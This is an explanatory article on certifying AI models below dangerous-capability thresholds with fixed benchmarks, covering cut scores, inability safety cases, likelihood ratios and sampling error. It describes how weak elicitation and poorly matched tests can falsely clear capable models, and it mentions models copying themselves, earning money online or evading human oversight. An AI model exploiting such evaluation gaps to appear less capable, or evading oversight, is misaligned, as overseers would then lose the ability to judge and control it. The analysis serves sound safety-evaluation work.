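# Using fixed benchmarks to certify that an AI model is below a capability threshold

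## What it means to certify that a model is below a threshold

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid's computers. The case for releasing a model has often rested on the inference that it lacks an ability because it failed a test of that ability. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that AI companies implicitly treat low benchmark scores as grounds for calling a model safe. The article illustrates the intuition with the example that a model that can't pass a biology quiz can hardly help anyone build a bioweapon.

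Failing a test is reasonable evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested, and for weak models that conclusion is surely right. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, clearly cannot design a pathogen. If a model might have the ability, the strength of this evidence depends on how often models with the ability would fail the test anyway.

### Capability thresholds and fixed benchmarks

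A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. Most of these policies contain capability thresholds, which developers check against test results. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes both setting and evaluating thresholds for cyber risks as challenging.

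Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes how the company tested the model, gives two examples of capability thresholds. A model reaches CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) if it could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. It reaches AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

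Both thresholds describe in prose what a model could bring about in the world, and an evaluator cannot safely test for CBRN-4 directly, so developers use stand-ins. The most convenient is a fixed benchmark, a set of test questions or tasks (called items) that stays the same from one model to the next. An evaluator can run the whole set on every new model and compare the results with those of earlier models. Other methods are slower and more expensive. In red-teaming, specialists probe a model by hand, and in an uplift trial, researchers compare people working with a model against people working without it.

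To decide from a benchmark score whether a model is below a capability threshold, a developer needs a cut score, the score that separates "cleared" from "not cleared". Anthropic calls this an "evaluation-specific threshold", which is easy to confuse with a capability threshold. A capability threshold describes an ability, while a cut score is only a position on one test, so a model can be above one and below the other.

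### Rule-out and rule-in evaluations

Anthropic divides its dangerous-capability tests into rule-out and rule-in evaluations, and most are rule-out. It uses rule-out evaluations to establish that a model is below a capability threshold. If the model misses the performance target, the company concludes that the model does not yet have the capabilities of concern. It uses rule-in evaluations, which have a higher bar, to look for positive evidence that a model has reached the threshold.

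Anthropic treats a score above the cutoff on a rule-out evaluation as showing only that the test is no longer useful for ruling the capability out, and explicitly rejects reading it as proof of danger. A model's success on a rule-in evaluation is not automatically decisive either, because the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the determination from all the evidence.

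In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which scores, if any, would rule a capability in or out, and whether they fixed those scores before running the test. Their sample text illustrates this asymmetry. An imaginary developer has a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting and registers in advance a cut score of 60%, the level that novices with an undergraduate science background reach. A score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. A score of 60% or more would be minor evidence that it has the skill, and would call for further testing. The developer reasons that picking the right option from a list is probably much easier than helping with real lab work, so a model that fails the test will not be able to help in the lab.

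The 2024 essay *dangerous capability tests should be harder* calls this a "weird one-directionality" and illustrates it with a series of biology tests. Models did impressively on a test of knowledge that nobody could simply look up, but that didn't show whether they could help with practical work. The start-up Future House then tested whether models could find the fault in a failed laboratory protocol, and they did far worse than PhD researchers. That result could reassure a developer. If the models had passed, though, the developer would have needed yet another test to learn whether they could guide a layperson through the same work.

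### The inability argument

The reasoning comes from the inability argument, which holds that a system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. This is one of the standard ways to build a safety case, a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to advanced AI. The paper compares the possible arguments to reasons for thinking that a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber might be in jail, or might be committed to obeying the law. The inability argument corresponds to the robber being an infant who cannot walk yet, so that it does not matter whether the door is locked.

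Clymer and colleagues break the argument into steps. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists the strategies that a user or the model itself could use to cause the bad outcome. It then designs safe proxy tasks such that a model unable to do them could not carry out those strategies. The model must fail these tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it (trains it further) to succeed at them. The developer must also argue that this fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model can do, that the inability will last as long as the model is in use, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as real attackers.

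On this account, a benchmark score is one step in a longer argument. The same is true of the cyberattack template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers at the time largely relied on inability arguments, explicitly or not. Their template starts with the least sophisticated ways a model could help an attacker, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. It then replaces the claim "this model is poor at discovering vulnerabilities" with the claim "this model failed this set of vulnerability-discovery tasks". Goemans and colleagues call this substitution. It is legitimate only if the developer separately supports the claim that the tasks and test conditions are representative of the real world.

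Clymer and colleagues rated capability tests as strong evidence when a model is far from having the dangerous ability, and recommended showing that distance, for instance by testing the model on easier versions of the same task. A model that fails even those has some margin of safety against later improvements in tools and prompting. But they rated the scalability of such tests as weak. Any system able to do half of all economically valuable cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too, and no accurate test could then rule them out. Anthropic reported with Opus 4.6 that ruling out abilities with confidence was already getting harder.

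### Four assumptions

A low score has more than one possible explanation. Perhaps the model lacks the ability. Perhaps it was unlucky with the questions, or the evaluators prompted it badly, or the test had little to do with the ability in the first place. Under the framework in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), assessors first check that the thing to be measured has a clear definition and that the measurements bear it out, and then identify the assumptions that rule out rival readings of the result. For a fixed benchmark with a cut score, the inference from failure to inability needs four:

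1. The benchmark taps something that the dangerous ability requires.
2. The observed score is close to the model's true score on items of that kind.
3. The test conditions drew out the best performance the model can give.
4. The cut score sits where the capability threshold does.

The argument is that any model with the dangerous ability would pass the test, this model did not pass, and so it does not have the ability. This works only if the tested skill is necessary for the harm. The skill need not be sufficient, so a quiz can be a good rule-out evaluation even if it is almost nothing like building a weapon. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes necessity an explicit condition and points out that it fails if there is an unanticipated route to the same harm.

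One illustrative proxy task in Clymer and colleagues' paper is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. It stands in for the feared outcome of a model that survives on the internet by earning money. A model that could not get through the sign-up page but could sell software would fail the proxy and still be able to earn money. Barnett and Thiergart think that, for human misuse, evaluators who know the field as well as the attackers do could perhaps justify the assumption that a model that fails the proxy lacks the ability. They see no clear way to justify it for models acting on their own, because a model may find routes that no person would take.

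A model's true score is the average it would get over an unlimited supply of similar items. A real benchmark contains only a sample of those items, sometimes a few dozen, so a model whose true score is slightly above the cutoff can score below it by chance.

A developer can prove that a model has an ability by showing the model using it, but can't demonstrate in the same way that a model lacks one. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing budget and training that bring out a model's best performance. When elicitation is poor, a model may fail mainly because of how it was tested. In the Future House study, for example, the human participants could use tools and the models could not.

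The choice of cut score needs its own justification. Another of Clymer and colleagues' sample proxy tasks is to answer more than half of a set of bioweapons-related questions correctly. They offer it only as an illustration, but a developer who used such a cut score in practice would need to explain why it chose 50% rather than 35% or 70%.

Even if all four assumptions hold, the certificate covers only one threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a developer who relies on being below a threshold must also justify the threshold itself, by explaining why systems below it are safe enough for the planned deployment. A model could be below every threshold in a company's policy and still be dangerous in a way that the policy's writers did not anticipate.

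### How much a failure is worth

In practice none of the four assumptions holds perfectly, so a failed test shifts the odds without settling the question. Medicine has a standard way to calculate the shift, because doctors face the same problem when a test for a disease comes back negative. The tool is the negative likelihood ratio, which Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019), in *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, define as the rate of negative results among people who have the condition divided by the rate among people who do not. Here the "condition" is having reached the capability threshold. Calling models that have reached it capable and the rest incapable, the rule is:

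odds of being capable after a failure = odds before × (share of capable models that fail ÷ share of incapable models that fail)

Suppose an evaluator thinks, before seeing any score, that there is a 20% chance that a model is capable. The prior odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. Suppose also that capable models fail the test 5% of the time and incapable ones 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.05 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.056. If the model fails, the odds that it is capable drop to 0.25 × 0.056, or about 0.014, which is a probability of about 1.4%.

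Counting models gives the same answer. Of 1,000 models like this one, 200 are capable and 800 are not. Ten of the capable models and 720 of the incapable ones fail, so 10 of the 730 failures come from capable models.

If capable models instead fail 60% of the time and nothing else changes, the failures include 120 capable models and the same 720 incapable ones. The chance that a failing model is capable is then 120 in 840, or about 14%. It was 20% before the test, so the evaluator has learned very little. The table adds two more hypothetical tests with the same prior.

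| Test | Capable models that fail | Incapable models that fail | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being capable after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | 5% | 90% | 0.056 | 1.4% |
| Too demanding | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 14.3% |
| Nearly impossible | 98% | 100% | 0.98 | 19.7% |
| Poor at separating | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | 11.1% |

Baeyens and colleagues report a rule of thumb that a ratio under 0.1 is strong evidence of absence, a ratio between 0.2 and 0.5 is weak evidence, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence. The nearly impossible test has a ratio very close to 1 because almost every model fails it, capable or not. That makes it worthless as a rule-out evaluation, which is easy to forget because a very hard benchmark sounds rigorous. It would be an excellent rule-in evaluation, since no incapable model in the table passes it and a single pass would therefore be conclusive. *Dangerous capability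 tests should be harder* calls for rule-in tests of this sort, where a pass would justify costly action.

The last row shows the opposite mistake, which is to assume that an evaluation can rule out a capability just because capable models hardly ever fail it. In this row, incapable models hardly ever fail either, and failures are only twice as common among them as among capable models. Baeyens and colleagues make the same criticism of the medical rule of thumb that a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules out a disease.

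The strength of a clearance also depends on the prior. If the evaluator starts with an 80% probability that the model is capable, instead of 20%, a failure on the well-matched test still leaves about an 18% chance that it is. The clearance would therefore be far weaker than for an earlier model that was less suspect, even if the test, cutoff and score were the same. Priors should rise as models improve in general.

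The 5% and the 90% are hard to obtain in practice. Clinical researchers estimate such rates by testing patients whose condition they already know from a trusted reference method. AI developers seldom have a comparable group of models known to be past the threshold, and they cannot have one if no model has reached it yet. Human experts are a partial substitute. If people who can do the dangerous task often score below the cut, that is a reason to expect capable models to do so too, though different things are difficult for models and for people.

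Running several tests helps only if each could miss a capable model for a different reason. Three independent failures on tests like the too-demanding one would lower the chance that the model is above the threshold from 20% to about 7%. If the model failed all three because the evaluators used the same weak prompts, the second and third failures would add almost no evidence.

### False clearance and false alarm

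A rule-out evaluation can produce a false clearance, where it declares a model below the capability threshold when it is not, or a false alarm, where it fails to clear a model that is below the threshold. The well-matched test, applied to 1,000 models, produces 10 false clearances and 80 false alarms. The false alarms are incapable models that happened to score above the cut.

The "false clearance rate" could mean the share of capable models that get cleared, which is 5% here, or the share of cleared models that are capable, which is 1.4%. The first figure describes the test, but the second also depends on the prior, so a low prior can make a bad test look good. An evaluator who starts out 98% sure that a model is incapable can report a risk of 2% or less after the model fails any benchmark, even the nearly impossible one, which would clear 98 of every 100 capable models.

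False alarms and false clearances do different kinds of harm. A false alarm can mean unnecessary security, delays or testing, which burden would-be users as well as the developer. After a false clearance, the developer releases a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it cannot take them back.

A developer can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the cut score. Lowering it makes clearance harder to get, so there are fewer false clearances but more false alarms. Luck with the questions raises some scores and lowers others, so it causes both kinds of error. But weak elicitation can only make a model look less capable than it is, so every wrong decision it causes is a false clearance.

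## Matching the benchmark and its cut score to the threshold

Before a developer sets a cut score, it has to show that the benchmark bears on the ability named in the capability threshold. A model could lose every game on a chess benchmark and still know a great deal of virology, so no cut score on that benchmark could rule out such knowledge. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability behind it. They developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can check directly, and evaluators have the same difficulty with dangerous capabilities.

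### From a score to a decision

Michael Kane, a theorist of educational measurement, treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from test scores, rather than of the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies his approach to machine learning by having the evaluator write down the intended inference and then check whether the evidence supports it. On this view, the same virology quiz could be valid for ranking models but not for certifying that they are below a capability threshold.

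Kane distinguished four kinds of inference: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For a quiz that clears any model scoring below human experts, they come to this:

1. The grader marked the answers correctly.
2. A low score on these questions means a low score on others like them.
3. A model that does badly on such questions could not give dangerous help in the real world.
4. A model below this particular mark can do without stronger safeguards.

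Strong evidence for one step in an argument does not make up for weak evidence for another. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, quotes Kane's remark that a chain of reasoning is "only as strong as its weakest link", and adds that steps can each be sound without forming a chain. Suppose one study finds that a model scores below virologists on a quiz, and another finds that novices without expert help fail in the laboratory. Together, these findings do not show that novices with the model would fail too, because neither study tested novices using the model. Reynolds also cites a real case in which companies advertised that the design of their AI legal-research tools kept them free of hallucinations (made-up content). When Magesh and colleagues tested the tools, they found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

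A rule-out evaluation needs a different kind of validity from an ordinary exam. A nursing exam has to cover most of the job, because a pass certifies that the candidate can do it. A rule-out evaluation can leave out most of the job, but irrelevant difficulty does much more harm. If a nursing exam has confusing instructions, some good nurses fail and have to retake it. The same flaw in a rule-out evaluation can make a capable model fail, and the developer then wrongly certifies it as below the threshold.

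### Is the tested skill necessary?

The extrapolation step depends on the tested skill being necessary, an assumption Anthropic sometimes states explicitly. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called a test of biological sequence design an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient" for designing new sequences. It said that failing an older set of AI research tasks showed that a model lacked abilities "likely prerequisite" to speeding up AI research. Such a claim can be false in at least three ways.

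Other people or tools may supply a skill that the model lacks. A benchmark tests a model, but the threat is usually a person using a model along with a search engine, specialist software and perhaps some colleagues. This matters most for thresholds about skilled users. CBRN-4 concerns help to a state weapons programme, which already employs trained scientists, so the model hardly needs to supply a skill that any trained scientist has. In the red-teaming of Mythos Preview, most of the experts could work with the model towards a plan that they judged to have only narrow gaps, although closing those gaps still took substantial outside expertise. A state programme might well have that expertise, while a novice would not. The experts also complained that the model favoured overcomplicated approaches and did not challenge bad assumptions, faults that an experienced scientist is more likely than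 a beginner to catch. Claims that the model must have a particular skill are therefore easier to defend for thresholds about novices.

A model can also help someone with a task it can't finish itself. In a trial with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology to write detailed plans for an unfamiliar biological problem. One group had the model, and the other had only the internet. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders didn't broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic had said in advance that it would need to see both a significant difference between the groups and some participants who fully succeeded, so help that fell short of full success could not meet the condition.

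In a long procedure, one fatal mistake can ruin everything, so a plan that is twice as good may still be worthless if the user cannot find and fix the remaining mistakes. Whether they can depends on who the user is.

The third problem is that models have uneven skills. McCaslin and colleagues' hypothetical developer assumed that multiple-choice questions are easier than real lab work, which is fairly safe to assume for people but may not be for models. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's long virology tasks and on a virology quiz, but worse than both Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. A developer who relied on that test alone would have rated the stronger biology model as the safer one. Snapshots from different points in the training of Opus 4.6 also had different strengths. Some did better on the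 biological and chemical tests and others on hacking or autonomous work, so Anthropic counted the highest score that any snapshot achieved.

The likelihood ratio can be used to calculate how much exceptions weaken the evidence from a failed test. On the well-matched test in the previous section, a model that failed had a 1.4% chance of being capable. Now suppose that a fifth of capable models could cause the harm without the tested skill, and that these models fail the test 90% of the time, as incapable models do. The share of capable models that fail then rises from 5% to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90%, or 22%. A model that fails now has about a 5.8% chance of being capable, four times the earlier figure. The test is still informative, but the exceptions account for most of its false clearances.

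Developers can reduce this problem by testing something that every plausible route requires, or by testing people and models together, as uplift trials do. Anthropic argues that to reach its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, a model would need to be able to combine published information and give the kind of guidance that a typical expert could. This requirement is broad, so it is harder to get around than a particular laboratory skill. But the strongest models increasingly meet it, and a test of it can't rule out the threshold capability in a model that passes.

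### How well benchmarks measure what they name

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed how language model benchmarks handle construct validity. Keyword search and automated screening narrowed down 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, and 29 experts then selected and coded the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. This is a problem for rule-out evaluations, because specialists who disagree about what "reasoning" is will also disagree about whether a model that fails a reasoning test lacks it.

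Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence for construct validity, and the reviewers counted even authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users want. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about one in eight took all their questions from whatever datasets were easy to get. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

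Bean and colleagues also found that 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which can be hard for a model to produce. They recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries. These steps are good practice for any benchmark that ranks models. When a benchmark is used to clear models, they also remove a direct cause of false clearance, because formatting errors can make a capable model score below the threshold.

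In the review, two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also covered academic benchmarks, many of which were not designed for certification. A company's private test for a specific threat could be better than these benchmarks, or it could be worse without outsiders finding out.

Even a sound benchmark may not measure the risk a regulator cares about. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined this problem for the European Union's AI Act, whose Code of Practice lists capabilities and tendencies that developers of the most powerful models should evaluate. They sorted all 194,955 questions in six public benchmarks by which of 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies each question tested. The benchmarks included MMLU, a large collection of academic exam questions.

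Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, sorted the questions. To check its work, researchers labelled 597 questions by hand. Agreement between the model's labels and theirs was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on the same kind of scale as above.

On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a tendency to hallucinate, partly because the method counted ordinary factual questions in that category. In the whole collection, 31 questions concerned offensive hacking and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

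The exact small counts should be treated with caution. With 17 relevant questions among 194,955, a sample of 597 would probably contain none of them, so the check is weak evidence of how well the model recognised the rarest categories. The choice of benchmarks matters more. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests such as HumanEval, and their six benchmarks did not include the specialist biology tests that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Their result therefore applies to popular general benchmarks, not to all testing for these dangers. A low score on such a benchmark is almost no evidence about the dangers, because hardly any of its questions concern them.

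### Where cut scores come from

Once a developer has a suitable test, it still has to choose a cut score. Exam boards have long had formal procedures for this, known as standard setting. Zieky and Perie's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* explains that there is no "true" cut score that a perfect panel could discover, and that different panels will set different ones. But the procedures make the judgement explicit, so that others can examine it.

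Many of the methods begin with a borderline test taker, someone whose skill is exactly on the line between passing and failing. The panel has to keep this person in mind, not the average passing or failing test taker. *Making the Cut* lists three strategies that American states generally use: the Angoff method (usually modified), the bookmark method and contrasting groups.

In the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971, each judge on a panel estimates the chance that a borderline person would answer each test question correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects such a person to get, and the average of these sums across judges is the cut score. The table shows an invented example with five questions and three judges.

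| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected score | 2.90 | 2.40 | 2.95 | 2.75 |

The cut score is 2.75 out of 5, or 55%. Scores on this test are whole numbers, so a candidate needs three correct answers to pass. Judge B alone would have set the cut score at 48% and Judge C at 59%. Real panels are larger because judges differ like this, and Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15 judges. People are also not very good at guessing how hard a question is for someone else, so Zieky and Perie describe a common practice in which the judges make a first round of estimates, see how real test takers did, and then revise their estimates.

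The bookmark method removes most of those guesses. The organisers give the test to real people, then arrange the questions in a booklet from easiest to hardest. Each judge reads through the booklet and places a bookmark where a borderline person's chance of answering correctly falls below an agreed level, often two in three. A statistical model that puts questions and people on one scale converts each bookmark into an ability level, and the panel combines these levels, typically by taking the median. The judges usually discuss their choices and repeat the exercise. The two-in-three level is a convention, and a different level would give a different cut score.

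In the contrasting-groups method, the panel judges people instead of questions. Judges who know the candidates' work sort them into qualified and unqualified without looking at their test scores. All the candidates take the test, and the organisers compare the two groups' scores. A natural cut score is the point where a candidate is equally likely to belong to either group. If half of the people who scored around 50 were qualified, the cut score would be 50. The organisers can move it if one kind of error is worse. Zieky and Perie give the example of airline pilots, where passing someone unfit does more harm than failing someone fit.

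All three methods are hard to apply to dangerous capabilities. Teachers can picture a borderline student because they have taught many, but nobody has seen a model that is only just able to give substantial help to a weapons programme. The bookmark method needs questions to have the same order of difficulty for every test taker, which may not be true of models with uneven abilities. The contrasting groups method would need models known to be above the threshold. The methods could still be useful with people as the reference. A panel could estimate how the least skilled person who could do the dangerous work would score, and explain its estimate question by question.

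### Human experts as the yardstick

AI developers generally use a simpler method to set cut scores. Anthropic says the cut scores on its tests usually represent either a reference person's performance or some absolute measure. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, call human expert performance a natural threshold for ruling out risk because readers can easily understand it.

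The biosecurity group SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), whose questions combine text and images. In its harder version, a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Human experts averaged 22.1% on this version, and Anthropic adopted that average as its cut score. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, more than twice the cut score, and Anthropic later reported 57.4% for Mythos Preview. With this cut score, the test can no longer be used to certify that either model is below the threshold.

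An average is easy to calculate, but an exam panel sets its pass mark on a different basis. Suppose that half of the experts score below their group's average, and that a model with the skills of any expert in the group would be dangerous. If capable models' scores are spread like the experts', half of those models would fall below a mark set at the average. If 90% of incapable models also fell below it, a failure would lower the chance that a model is capable only from 20% to about 12%. A mark at the score of the weakest expert who could do the harm would miss fewer capable models. If only exceptional virologists could give dangerous help, though, the average would be a cautious choice. Without some evidence of how VCT scores relate to dangerous skill, nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth.

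The cut score also applies to only one version of the test. OpenAI tested o3 on an easier version, in which the model picks a single answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio tested them on the harder version, o3 got 44% and o1 got 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have been too close to their limit to show the improvement. A developer who compared the 59% with the experts' 22.1% on the harder version would exaggerate the model's lead.

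A developer can have a human baseline and still not know where to set the cut score. SecureBio also wrote questions on "creative biology", the unusual knowledge that someone would need to engineer harmless organisms in new ways. Biology PhDs scored 14% on a subset of them, and Opus 4.6 scored 60.3% on the test. Anthropic expected models that do poorly on it to be unable to help with creative weapons development, but said it was unclear where to set a "passing score". It could have compared each model with the previous one instead, but it pointed out that a series of small improvements can take models past an important threshold without any one of them looking alarming. It therefore did not treat the test as strong evidence for ruling anything out, and it dropped the test from its report on Mythos Preview.

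Another option is to set two cut scores with a gap between them. On Anthropic's long virology tasks, a score below 50% ruled out the lower of its two biological thresholds, a score above 80% counted towards ruling it in, and a score in between called for more evidence. Developers still have to judge where to set the cut scores, but a one-point difference can't completely reverse the verdict.

### How Anthropic moved a mark

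Anthropic changed the cut score between rounds of one of its biology trials. People with PhD-level training wrote a detailed laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, and graders checked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Fewer failures meant that the model was more helpful. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had registered that an average below 4.5 failures (25% of the 18) in the group using the model would be an important signal of increasing capability. In the February 2026 report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the cut score to 1.8 failures (10%).

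Anthropic said it made the change after further analysis and consultation with experts. It believed the new mark better represented the bottlenecks people face when they try to physically carry out a complex protocol.

| Who wrote the protocols | Average critical failures | Below the old mark of 4.5? | Below the new mark of 1.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using Opus 4 | 8.4 | No | No |
| People using Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | No | No |
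| People using Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | No | No |
| People using Mythos Preview | 4.3 | Yes | No |
| Mythos Preview working alone with tools | 4.0 | Yes | No |

The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, which missed both marks, but it did to Mythos Preview two months later. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the model averaged 4.0 in five runs by itself. Both averages would have crossed the old mark, but Anthropic compared them only with the new one. The participants' margin was small, since about three more failures across their 12 protocols would have raised the average to the old mark or above it. The groups also had different amounts of time, from two days with Opus 4 to four with Opus 4.5, so the trend from model to model is less clear than it looks in the table.

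There is a good case for the stricter mark. If one critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure, a group could cross the old mark with four such failures in every protocol. No participant using Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol, and the best protocol still had two critical failures. Anthropic also announced the change before publishing any result that depended on it.

Still, the revision widened the range of results that count as reassuring. Whether that was right depends on how easily a real team could find and correct the remaining errors, and a count of errors in a written plan doesn't measure that. Zieky and Perie accept that policymakers may adjust a cut score for good reasons, but advise them to document the rationale as if someone will later have to reconstruct and defend every detail. Anthropic published the old and new marks and a short reason for the change, but not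 the analysis or expert advice behind them.

### Results that would change the conclusion

A cut score is of little use if crossing it would not change anything. In June 2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their results indicated safety, or what results would have changed their conclusion. OpenAI said that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, but OpenAI didn't explain why this fell short of the dangerous level. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern, but mostly didn't explain what the marks on individual tests meant or which tests the conclusion depended on.

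Google DeepMind was criticized for reporting Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without a human comparison. Reed and colleagues later added expert scores. The model beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of the VCT. AI Lab Watch did concede that DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, even without a stated cut score.

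Reed and colleagues reached a similar verdict more systematically. They checked the same three companies' reports from spring 2025, chosen because they were among the most detailed available, against the STREAM reporting standard. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, and the team sent its assessments to the companies for comment. None of the reports stated concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions about what the model could do.

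Anthropic's 2026 reports are more specific, giving a cut score for most of the biology tests and some explanation of where it came from. But the final conclusion still depends only loosely on those scores. Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests for the higher biological threshold, so they no longer helped show that the model was below it. Anthropic still judged the model to be below that threshold, based mainly on uplift trials and red-teaming by experts.

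## Sampling error and the burden of proof

Even with a suitable benchmark and a defensible cut score, a model's result is partly luck. Suppose the cut score is 50% and a model answers 45 of 100 questions correctly. Its true score could easily be 40% or 52%. If it is 52%, the model belongs above the cut score.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the basic statistics for AI evaluators. It treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The standard error measures how far the score on such a draw typically falls from the true score. For right-or-wrong questions it is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share correct and n is the number of questions. In this example it is about 5 percentage points, and the true score usually lies within two standard errors of the observed one. The paper is mostly about comparing models with each other. To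 certify a model, an evaluator also has to decide whether unclear results count for or against certification.

### Two starting assumptions

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands unless the data would be very unlikely if it were true. By convention, "very unlikely" often means a chance of 5% or less. An evaluator could assume that the model is below the mark, and refuse clearance only if the score is significantly above it. Or the evaluator could assume that the model is at or above the mark, and clear the model only if the score is significantly below the mark.

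Suppose a test has four questions and the mark is 50%. A model with a true score of exactly 50% gets all four questions right one time in 16, or 6.25% of the time. That is more than 5%, so even a perfect score does not overturn the first assumption, that the model is below the mark, and every model is cleared. A model at the mark also gets all four questions wrong 6.25% of the time, so under the second assumption even a score of zero is not enough to clear a model.

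| Questions | Most correct answers that still clear, assuming the model is below the mark | Most correct answers that still clear, assuming it is at or above the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | None |
| 10 | 8 | 1 |
| 20 | 14 | 5 |
| 100 | 58 | 41 |
| 500 | 268 | 231 |

The starting assumption matters less on a large test, but on a small one it largely determines the result. If evaluators presume that a model is below the threshold, its developer can win clearance by using a test with fewer questions. Under the opposite presumption, a noisy test makes clearance harder to get, which gives the developer a reason to build a better one. A rule-out certificate should therefore start from the assumption that the model is at or above the threshold. Luck with the questions will then clear such a model at most 5% of the time.

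Clearing any model whose raw score is below the threshold puts the burden of proof on neither side. A model whose true score is exactly at the threshold would pass nearly half the time.

Researchers in other fields often get the burden of proof wrong too. Halsey (2025) writes in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that around half of scientific papers wrongly treat a non-significant result as showing that there is no effect.

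### How drug regulators handle the problem

Drug regulators face this problem when a company tests a new drug for a disease that already has an effective treatment. Giving patients a placebo would often be unethical, so the company compares the new drug with the old one. It could run a tiny trial, find no significant difference and declare the new drug just as good. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prevents this by reversing the starting assumption. In the non-inferiority trials described in the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse than the old one by at least a certain margin. The company must fix the margin in advance and show that the upper end of the confidence interval for the shortfall is below it.

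In a rule-out evaluation, the model's true score corresponds to the shortfall and the cut score to the margin. The FDA's guidance covers only whether drugs work. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also covers trials meant to show that a drug does not unacceptably raise the risk of a side effect, which is closer to certifying a model.

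Reversing the assumption does not protect against a badly run trial. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, warn that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". They imagine a botched randomisation in which half of each group gets the new drug and half gets the old one. Both groups do about equally well, so the new drug looks non-inferior however bad it is. Regulators use the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to detect a real difference. The European Medicines Agency points out that a lack of assay sensitivity makes a false finding of non-inferiority more likely, but not a false finding of superiority.

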